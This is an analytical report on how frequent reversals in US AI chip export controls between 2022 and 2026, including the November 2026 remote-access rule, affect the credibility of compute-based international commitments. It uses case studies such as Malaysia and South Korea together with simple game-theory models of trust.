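# Policy reversals and the credibility of compute-based international commitments

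## What is a compute-based commitment, and why must it be believed?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, together with the chips and data centres that provide it. A compute-based commitment is a promise by one state to others about chips, data centres or how their owners use them. Since October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, governments have made such promises to buyers, fellow suppliers and rivals. They have also changed their chip rules often, and other states have to decide how much to rely on the next promise.

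Malaysia has planned on a large scale around access to US chips. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and has approved 117 projects, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, filed a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a US licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Data centres that already supply large amounts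 of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

A property consultant in Johor, the state where most of the building is happening, told Mustaffa that projects dependent on Chinese customers could now struggle to find funding. An unnamed former project manager guessed that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". One person's guess, made within days of the rule, is better evidence of mood than of investment.

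The Malaysian government partly complied. Its trade minister told operators to follow the US rules. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that chips made in Malaysia by US companies could go only to the United States, as Washington wanted, but that he would not accept the same limit on companies from China or elsewhere. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). Such compliance is poor evidence of trust, because a government without another supplier may accept terms that it expects to change again. Trust matters more when the government next decides whether to approve a large data centre, which will take years to pay for itself and depends on chips that a later rule could cut off.

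### Why chips, and how an export control works

Governments use chips as leverage because few firms can supply them. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on sale, factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest circuits. A government with legal authority over any of these firms can cut off supplies that buyers cannot quickly replace.

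Officials can also count chips, unlike ideas or algorithms. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, would have capped most countries at the equivalent of 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2025 to 2027. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), its designers assumed that scale would drive the next breakthroughs in AI, so a limit on quantity would restrict frontier developers without affecting most commercial users. The November 2026 rule rests on similar reasoning. BIS set the threshold for "significant" compute at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which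 is far more than a small business rents but far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model.

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the US list for commercial goods with possible military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence for a listed item depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The bureau's *Part 750* describes how BIS handles an application. BIS has nine days to approve it, announce its intent to deny it, return it or refer it to other departments, mainly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation, and BIS treats any that don't reply as having no objection. Disagreements go through a series of committees and can reach the president. The whole process is limited to 90 days, but several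 kinds of delay don't count towards the limit, including time spent getting assurances from a foreign government.

A government can open or close a trade without changing its list of controlled goods, by changing how officials review licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while under case-by-case review they have no default answer. In January 2026 BIS moved exports of the Nvidia H200 and comparable or weaker chips from the United States to China from presumptive denial to case-by-case review. It attached conditions such as testing by an independent US laboratory and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to US users. The chips stayed on the list and exporters still needed a licence, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026),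 because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

US controls also reach goods made elsewhere. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's foreign-direct product rules, a foreign-made item can fall under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software and is going to a destination the rule covers. For advanced computing chips, the rule covers every destination, and BIS kept that worldwide coverage in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Malaysian buyer therefore can't avoid US controls by having Nvidia's chips shipped from Taiwan instead of California.

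### Four kinds of promise

Control over chips gives a government several different things to promise, and each exposes a different partner to a different loss.

A supply promise is a promise to let a partner buy or keep using advanced chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a partnership around a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The buying government and the banks and power companies behind the project have to believe such a promise, because their building, grid connection and long electricity contracts lose most of their value if the chips stop coming. To keep the promise, officials must go on issuing licences. The Carnegie Endowment recounts how the Emiratis and Microsoft grew frustrated while waiting for licences under an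 earlier deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

In a joint-control promise, suppliers agree with one another to withhold chips or chipmaking tools from the same buyers. Japan and the Netherlands made one in 2023, when they restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment after talks with Washington about China. Each supplier has to believe that the others will keep their restrictions and that the security argument for the sacrifice will still be valid in a few years. If it is wrong, it has given up sales and angered Beijing while a competitor takes the business. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain restricted chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) warned that Washington might now "find it difficult to credibly make similar demands"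 of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. This forecast, written within days of the deal, was based on argument and private conversations with policymakers; no ally had yet refused a request on those grounds.

A relief promise is a commitment to ease a control if the other side does something in return. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, a country in the large middle tier could double its cap of 50,000 chips by signing an agreement with the US government. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* adds that companies could separately exceed the caps if they met strict security and reporting standards. The state that moves first must trust the other to keep its promise, and its own concession may be hard to reverse. The Carnegie Endowment, for instance, suggested that Washington press the Gulf states to end their investments in Chinese AI and semiconductors in exchange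 for chips. A government that sells those holdings cannot easily buy them back, but the United States can restore a licence requirement in a day.

In a restraint promise, a state undertakes to limit its own AI development or use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement set no limit on compute and provided no way to check compliance. A more ambitious agreement might cap the size of training runs and have inspectors count chips or monitor data centres. A restraint promise is made to a rival, which risks falling behind if it slows its own programme while the other side carries on. Counting chips would help the rival detect cheating, but it would not stop the other side from openly withdrawing from the agreement.

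These differences affect how each audience will read a change of policy. Loosening controls on sales to China does not cut off a data centre in Johor, but it weakens the case that Washington put to the Dutch. The tighter rule of November 2026 unsettles buyers in South-East Asia but may reassure an ally that wanted proof of US resolve. Counting rule changes without noting their direction, or who had relied on the old rule, would miss these effects.

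### Credibility and the commitment problem

Credibility is the degree to which others believe that a state will keep a promise. It depends on the audience as well as the speaker, so a government can intend to keep its word and still persuade nobody. Belief matters because the state that receives the promise usually has to act before it can find out whether the promise will hold, for example by starting construction, cancelling orders, selling a stake or slowing a programme.

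A commitment problem arises when a promise would benefit both sides but the promiser will later gain by breaking it. Suppose Washington offers Malaysia a steady supply of chips. Before construction starts, Washington has good reason to make the offer and mean it, because it wins sales for US companies and keeps Chinese suppliers out. Once the data centers are built, Malaysia cannot get its money back, and Washington loses little by adding conditions. If Malaysian officials expect this, they will approve fewer projects or look for another supplier, and both governments will be worse off than they would be under a promise that Washington kept.

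None of this requires bad faith. The officials who made the offer may lose an election, or a smuggling case may change their view of the risk. The government that has already built loses just as much in either case, although the reason may well affect what it believes next time.

### Reversal without breach

A reversal is an official act that undoes an earlier official act or announced position on the same matter. A breach is a failure to do what a state promised another state, so a reversal is a breach only if there was such a promise. Most chip rules contain no such promise. They are unilateral acts of domestic regulation, and US law makes them easy to change. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses*, every export licence is "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice", even if the licence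 holder has done nothing wrong. In a 2011 notice, BIS made clear that it could also revoke a licence to stop a transaction in which the United States had later acquired an interest, including a foreign policy interest. The statute behind the controls lets BIS change the rules themselves without advance notice or public comment.

The treatment of cloud computing is a good example of a reversal that broke no promise. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export subject to its regulations. Data centres outside China could therefore rent out chips that Chinese companies could not legally import. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the November 2026 rule "materially narrows" that carve-out without wholly abandoning the earlier position. An advisory opinion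 explains how an agency reads its own regulations, without promising any foreign government that the reading will last. Investors in Johor nevertheless relied on BIS's reading. They may also face a dispute over earlier deployments that served Chinese customers remotely, because Morrison Foerster describes BIS's current assertions about the legal status of those deployments as "contestable".

A government that withdraws an offer of relief before anyone has accepted it has reversed its policy, but withdrawing the relief after the other state has delivered its side of the bargain is a breach. Reversals and breaches are harder to tell apart under joint control, since much of it rests on understandings that the governments have not published. Chatham House criticized the Nvidia and AMD deal without relying on a broken term. It argued that Washington had undercut the reasons it gave its allies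 for bearing the cost, and that they would remember this the next time it asked.

The following sections examine whether frequent lawful reversals in a state's chip policy make other states less likely to believe its later promises, including promises of a different kind. A buyer that lost its licences has an obvious reason to discount the same government's next supply promise. It is much less obvious that China should doubt an American pledge to limit training runs because BIS changed the licensing terms for Malaysia.

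Scholars of international politics disagree about whether a government's past conduct affects the credibility of its promises. Some think it does, so a government that often changes course will have more trouble convincing others of its next promise. Others think states look only at present interests and power. On this view, Malaysia should ignore the record of US chip rules and ask what Washington will gain next year from keeping the chips in Johor running.

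## How often have the chip rules been reversed?

Between October 2022 and early December 2026, the United States reversed its chip export policy seven times. It undid none of its chip controls in the first 31 months, then reversed six policies between May 2025 and January 2026 and a seventh in November 2026.

The count includes an act only if it undoes all or a large part of an earlier official act or announced position on the same matter. Further tightening of an existing control is an adjustment and is not counted. An announcement and the legal text that later puts it into effect count once. Proposals the government never adopted and decisions by chip companies do not count. The Entity List is the BIS register of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with listed goods. The table leaves out routine additions to it, because naming another company under an existing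 policy does not change the policy.

| Act | Date | Legal form | Direction | States mainly affected | Time until undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position that renting out computing power is not an export | 2009, reaffirmed 2014 | Advisory opinions | Looser | China, countries hosting data centres | 12 years after reaffirmation, in part |
| First controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | 7 October 2022 | Interim final rule | Tighter | China | 39 months for the refusal of H200-class chips; the rest stands |
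| Wider chip thresholds | October 2023 | Interim final rule | Tighter | China | Not undone, apart from the H200 change |
| Standing authorisation for Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China | October 2023 | Validated end-user status | Looser | South Korea, China | 23 months |
| Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more tools | December 2024 | Interim final rule | Tighter | China, South Korea | Not undone |
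| AI Diffusion Rule | 15 January 2025 | Interim final rule | Tighter | Worldwide | 4 months |
| Foundry due-diligence rule | 16 January 2025 | Interim final rule | Tighter | Countries with chip factories or designers | Not undone |
| H20 licence requirement | April 2025 | Notice to Nvidia | Tighter | China | 3 to 4 months |
| Design-software licence requirement | May 2025 | Letters to companies | Tighter | China | 5 weeks |
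| End of the Samsung and SK Hynix authorisation | 2 September 2025 | Published rule | Tighter | South Korea, China | Not undone, but annual licences followed |
| Affiliates Rule on subsidiaries of listed firms | 30 September 2025 | Interim final rule | Tighter | China | 41 days, by suspension |
| H200 sales to China | December 2025, rule in January 2026 | Presidential announcement, final rule, tariff proclamation | Looser | China | Not undone |
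| Worldwide permit rule | 26 February 2026 | Draft | Tighter | Worldwide | 15 days (not counted) |
| Remote-access rule | 19 November 2026 | Interim final rule | Tighter | China, Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | In force |

The first row is older than the chip controls, but the position still stood when they began.

### Tightening without reversal, 2022 to January 2025

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It used an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. The controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China, with a slower link between processors (400 gigabytes a second instead of 600), according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

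In October 2023, a slower link stopped exempting chips from the licence requirement. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) based the controls on a chip's total processing performance and on that performance relative to its size, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences too. BIS also required licences worldwide for certain uses on behalf of companies with a Chinese parent, so that Chinese companies could not avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary abroad. Nvidia then designed the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer cores but fast memory, which suited it to running AI models more than to training them.

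Chinese companies that had planned around the A800 lost their supplier under the 2023 rule, just as they would have under a reversal. The rule was still an adjustment, because BIS had never announced that chips below the first threshold would stay legal. The December 2024 changes were also adjustments. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US jurisdiction over chipmaking tools produced abroad. That month's package also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and added 140 Chinese and China-linked entities to the Entity List.

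The Biden administration exempted some foreign-owned factories in China from certain controls. In October 2023, South Korea's presidential office announced that Samsung and SK Hynix could keep sending US equipment to their Chinese plants indefinitely. Both companies had validated end-user status, which lets a named site receive specified US goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

The AI Diffusion Rule came five days before President Biden left office. It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could trade advanced chips freely. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries faced licence requirements and limits on total computing power. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to comply with the rest, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher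 Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

A day later, BIS published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which applies to foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Foundries must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise in one of several ways. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry rule and later tightened it.

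### Six reversals in eight months

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the compliance dates, BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement but had not settled what it would contain. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster notes that exporters could not tell whether the parts restating older guidance still applied. The reach of the older controls was also disputed. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sales of advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent needed a licence, wherever the buyer was, while Trump officials disagreed about whether the controls had ever had a loophole, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

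The H20 reversal was quicker and less tidy. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China. BIS granted one that summer, and in August it emerged that the US government would take 15% of the proceeds from the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308. BIS kept the licence requirement but began approving applications, which had the same effect for Nvidia's Chinese customers as lifting it. The Congressional Research Service is inconsistent on the dates. It dates the original control to May in one place but cites Nvidia's April filing in another, and it dates the approval to both July and August.

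Selling licences for a share of revenue also raised a legal problem, because the US Constitution prohibits taxes on exports and a statute bars BIS from charging fees for export licences. Some former officials also objected that Washington was trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, after years of refusing to negotiate with Beijing on those terms.

The shortest-lived control covered chip-design software. In late May 2025, BIS wrote to Synopsys and other sellers that sales to China needed a licence. BIS withdrew the requirement in early July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to US firms. American manufacturers use the magnets in motors and other equipment, and had few other suppliers.

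In September BIS tightened controls by removing the Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China from the validated end-user programme, effective 31 December 2025. Reuters reported at the end of December that Washington had given both companies an annual licence to bring chipmaking equipment into those plants during 2026. Production could continue, but the companies now had permission for one year instead of indefinitely.

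The Affiliates Rule followed on 30 September. The Entity List had applied only to the organisations on it, so a listed company could often buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. The rule extended the restrictions to affiliates, with a threshold of 50% ownership. BIS suspended it on 10 November for one year. As that year ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule will come back into effect on that date unless BIS acts again.

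The H200 was a larger concession than the H20. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the January 2026 rule covered chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. According to the Federal Register notice, the rule eased review only for exports from the United States. BIS still presumed denial for shipments to China from third countries and for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

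That restriction helps the government collect revenue. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China must first enter the United States for testing by a US laboratory. A presidential proclamation issued a day after the rule put a 25% tariff on these imports. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that collecting the government's share as an import duty may avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes.

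CNAS estimated that the volume cap would let China buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, more than twice what its own factories would probably produce in 2026. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested, according to a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). These approvals may not all have led to sales, but they show that case-by-case review was a real change from the earlier policy of refusal.

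Three of these six reversals undid the Trump administration's own decisions, all within about four months: the H20 requirement, the software requirement and the Affiliates Rule. The other three undid Biden-era policy.

### A replacement that lasted 15 days

In early 2026 the Commerce Department was drafting the promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule. The draft would have required US permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators (specialised AI chips) worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). On paper this was wider than the Diffusion Rule, which had exempted 18 partners. Commerce sent the draft to other agencies for review, and a public notice appeared on 26 February.

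On 13 March Commerce withdrew a draft rule that called for global AI chip permits. The Reuters journalist Freifeld called this the administration's latest "backpedaling", while a US official replied that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". The main count excludes this withdrawal because governments often abandon drafts and the administration had not announced this one as its policy. But buyers of US chips could already read in the press what the administration was considering, and it withdrew the draft without saying what it would do instead, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) records.

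Together with the H200 decision, these months made it hard to tell where policy was heading. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, found "mixed signals" in January alone, when Washington opened H200 sales while Congress was considering limits on Chinese cloud access to the same class of chips. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* attributes the confusion to officials not having decided what end state the controls were supposed to bring about.

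### The rule of November 2026

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its central provision requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance to firms headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case.

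An operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work among small sites, because BIS adds together "linked" data centres that share resources and balance work as one system. If an operator imports chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI developer, the change of use triggers the licence requirement. This applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export. Mixing US chips into foreign-made equipment does not avoid the requirement either. BIS exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media because it does not regard them as the same security threat.

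Months before the rule appeared, IST had described this kind of control as a move from blocking shipments to managing the use of compute over time. An ordinary export control has little further effect on a host country once a licensed shipment has arrived, but a control on use continues for as long as the data centre runs, and each new customer may again raise the question of whether that use is allowed.

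The rule's other main provision is a new licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The exemption for US-headquartered companies depends on reports from the exporters, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so other countries have no assurance that the requirement won't be extended to them. BIS also listed possible consequences for governments that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system.

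Data centres that already serve Chinese firms above the threshold have a 90-day grace period that ends on 17 February 2027. BIS does not specify in that provision which restrictions would then apply to an operator without a licence. Shipments already in transit get a separate 30-day grace period if they meet certain conditions. The public can comment until 19 January, about four weeks before the data centres' deadline, and BIS could still change the rule after that.

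The rule also gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not restricted when the customer is from a country that needs a licence. And it finally deletes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

The rule's change to cloud policy matters most for the count of reversals, because it withdraws much of the permission BIS had given in its advisory opinions. BIS presents the control as a logical extension of existing ones, which is also fair, because the rule extends a policy on China by overturning a position on cloud computing. The same document removes the Diffusion Rule, but that does not count again because BIS had already abandoned it in May 2025.

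Lawyers had expected some control on remote access for months, but its timing was partly due to a scandal. The week before, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after the disclosure of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation for possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. On 13 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to act, according to Associated Press' *Bessent blames Lutnick’s U.S. Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips* (2026). Three days later BIS filed the rule. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen this happen before. Foreign officials who had spent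 18 months discussing the next chip rule with Commerce might reasonably doubt that it was the right department to talk to.

The H200 policy remains legally in force. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling US$2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing had been withholding approval for large imports, so the halt may not have resulted from US policy. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits. Little trade now takes place under the US permission, but the count includes only official acts,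 so it records no reversal.

### China's controls on its own exports

China has changed course on the supply side as well, mostly with materials that chipmakers and other manufacturers need. On 9 October 2025, nine days after the Affiliates Rule appeared, its commerce ministry announced broad new controls on rare earths, covering even some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. It suspended them for a year on 7 November, 29 days after announcing them. Every US measure in the table lasted longer except the withdrawn draft.

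Other Chinese measures followed a similar course. In April 2025 Beijing barred exports of dual-use items, goods with both civilian and military uses, to 16 US entities. It later suspended the ban, and on 10 November 2026 it began a further two-month suspension, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Exporters can therefore supply those entities again, but they must still apply for licences. A separate pause on controls affecting gallium, germanium and other minerals was due to lapse on 27 November 2026, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Three days earlier, Beijing extended it to 27 January 2027, as Xinhua reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

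Under the coding rule for the US table, those count as three Chinese reversals, all suspensions. Many of the pauses on both sides now expire in January 2027. Washington first suspended the Affiliates Rule for twelve months, but the latest extension lasts two months, which gives a company with foreign suppliers very little time to plan.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) also published a draft that would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. It would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites and apps or technology already made public through open-source releases. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect. The draft tightens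 China's controls without reversing an earlier position.

### Two reversals, seven or ten

The US count falls sharply to two if a reversal must completely remove an earlier measure that had taken practical effect. Those two are the software licences of 2025 and the Samsung and SK Hynix authorisation. Other cases fail this test because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, kept the H20 licence requirement while granting licences, and suspended the Affiliates Rule without repealing it. H200s still need a licence, and data centres may still rent smaller amounts of compute to Chinese firms.

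A looser definition that counts drafts and partial reversals raises the total to ten. It includes the withdrawn permit rule and the licence requirement for the five countries, which restores part of what BIS had dropped in May 2025. It also includes the annual licences that gave Samsung and SK Hynix back some of what they had lost.

The middle figure is the most useful for judging credibility. The strict definition excludes the H20 and H200 decisions, although both changed what Chinese companies could buy and what US allies could assume about US policy. The loose definition gives a 15-day draft the same weight as a change that affected billions of dollars in sales. Under all three definitions, every reversal falls after April 2025. An average over the whole period, about one reversal every seven months on the middle count, is therefore too high for the earlier part and too low for the later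 part. Because a single administration made all seven reversals, it is also impossible to tell from the count whether such reversals are typical of the US government or only of that administration.

### Is the long-run trend simply tighter?

Morrison Foerster tells its clients that "the long-term trend line is clear" and that BIS has expanded its controls "in fits and starts" since October 2022. If that is right, the reversals only interrupt that expansion, and a foreign government that expects the rules to keep tightening will seldom be badly wrong.

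The table shows that the core of the 2022, 2023 and 2024 packages is still in force. China has less lawful access to advanced chips, memory and chipmaking tools than it had before October 2022, and since November 2026 it has also had less access to foreign data centres.

The reading is weaker for the period since January 2025. Five of the seven reversals loosened policy. BIS undid or suspended four of the six 2025 restrictions in the table within about four months, leaving only the foundry rule and the end of the Korean authorisation. In December 2026 a Chinese company has a better legal chance of buying an H200 from the United States than it had two years earlier, and most of the world faces lighter licensing than the Diffusion Rule would have imposed. A forecast of steady tightening made in early 2025 would have been right about cloud computing and South Korea but wrong about the chips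 at the centre of the policy.

Malaysia's experience shows why even a correct forecast of the trend may not help much. In January 2025 Washington published a cap on the chips Malaysia could import. It dropped the cap in May, prepared a worldwide permit rule in February 2026, withdrew it in March and imposed a licence requirement in November. Only the last of these five moves changed what a Malaysian buyer could legally import. A planner in Kuala Lumpur who expected controls from the start was right, but could not have known whether they would come before or after construction.

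### Did any of the reversals break a promise?

Most of the reversals broke no identifiable promise to another government. The opinions on cloud computing were advice to exporters. The Diffusion Rule's relief for middle-tier countries ended before the rule began to operate. By licensing the H20 and H200, Washington weakened its case for allies to restrict their own sales, but no published agreement required it to keep refusing licences.

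At least two of the reversals helped carry out bargains with China. BIS lifted the software controls after China agreed to license magnets again. It suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a truce under which Beijing suspended measures of its own. According to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), both governments renewed their pauses in November 2026 after a video call between senior officials. If anything, these reversals gave Beijing evidence that Washington would keep its side of a bargain.

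The imposition of the software controls is more contentious than their removal. The United States imposed them about two weeks after agreeing a tariff truce with China in Geneva. On 2 June 2025 China's commerce ministry accused the United States of violating the truce, citing the software controls and new BIS guidance against the use of Huawei's AI chips. The joint statement from Geneva committed Washington to lower tariffs and did not mention export controls, so the accusation rests on what China thought the truce implied. US officials accused China of holding back rare earths. The joint statement gives more support to that accusation, because in it China agreed to suspend or remove its non-tariff countermeasures.

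South Korea has the strongest case. Its government announced in 2023 that two of its largest companies could keep supplying their Chinese plants indefinitely, and the companies planned on that basis. It is debatable whether this was a promise between states or only a favourable licensing decision, since BIS can revoke validated end-user status and the annual licences kept the plants supplied. Either way, the "indefinite" permission lasted 23 months, which officials in Seoul can weigh when deciding how far to rely on the next US assurance.

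## What does game theory say about trusting a state that changes course?

A government may announce a policy sincerely, learn nothing new, and still want to do something else when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that it can affect even a government that never changes its goals and knows exactly how its policies work. This happens because firms and other governments act on the policy they expect, and once they have acted, the government no longer needs to persuade them. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) describes the problem as fundamental to many policy decisions, such as setting tax rates and monetary policy.

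The proof needs only two periods, with a government setting a policy and firms making a decision in each. The firms' first decision depends partly on the policy they expect in the second period. Once that period arrives, the first decision has already been made, so a government that picks the best policy available at that point ignores how the firms' expectations of its policy shaped that decision. An optimal plan would take that effect into account. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if the later policy has no influence on the earlier decision, or if the earlier decision makes no difference to the government's goals. Neither exception applies to a data centre, because investors build it expecting chips later and the supplier state wants it built.

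The payoffs and probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrative, not estimates of how any real state behaves. Suppose Washington gains 10 if Malaysia builds data centres around US chips and the supply stays steady, 11 if Malaysia builds and Washington then adds conditions, and nothing if Malaysia doesn't build. Malaysia gains 2 from a steady supply but loses 6 if the conditions arrive after construction. Before construction, Washington wants Malaysia to expect a steady supply, but afterwards it does better by adding conditions. Malaysian officials who foresee this do not build, so Washington misses out on the 10 because it would have added conditions to gain 1 more.

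Kydland and Prescott give everyday cases. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would not have invented it. The pair also suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were holding back investment in new supplies because they expected price controls. People can also exploit a government's predictable generosity by building houses on a flood plain because they know the army will then build levees.

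Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that kept adjusting a tax credit for investment. It chose the best credit given how firms were behaving, firms adapted to the new credit, and the government chose again. In one simulation, the first two adjustments helped, but after the third the economy deteriorated and ended up decidedly worse than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the process never settled and the swings grew with each round. Their case for fixed rules therefore does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil". Chip policy has followed a similar pattern since 2022. BIS set a threshold, Nvidia designed the A800 to fit under it, BIS moved the threshold, and Nvidia designed the H20, with each step a reasonable response to the one before.

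Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, although the two-period argument, taken literally, predicts that it would never build. Its officials must think that governments sometimes resist the temptation, and they need a way to judge how often.

### Learning from a record

Let p be a partner's estimate of the chance that a state will keep its promise. If the partner relies on the promise, it gains G when the state keeps it and loses L when the state reverses it. If the partner hedges, by spending on alternatives so as to lose less from a broken promise, it gets 0. Relying is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, so the partner should rely only if

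p ≥ L / (G + L).

For Malaysia, the gain from a kept promise is G = 2 and the loss from a reversal is L = 6, so trusting the promise is worthwhile only if the probability that it holds is above 0.75. A promise that is merely more likely than not to hold falls short, because the loss from a reversal is three times the gain from a kept promise.

The partner also needs a rule for updating its estimate as evidence arrives. A common choice is the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about an unknown probability with two numbers. With Beta(4,1), the partner starts as if it had already seen four kept promises and one reversal, so p = 4/5, or 0.80. Each kept promise then adds one to the first number, and each reversal adds one to the second. The partner is willing to rely on the state at first, but one reversal lowers p to 4/6, or 0.67, and the partner stops relying on it.

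| Reversals seen | Estimate p immediately afterwards | Kept promises needed before the partner relies again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 8 |

Each reversal after the first takes three kept promises to offset, because L is three times G. The first takes only two because the partner's initial impression of the state was slightly better than the partner required.

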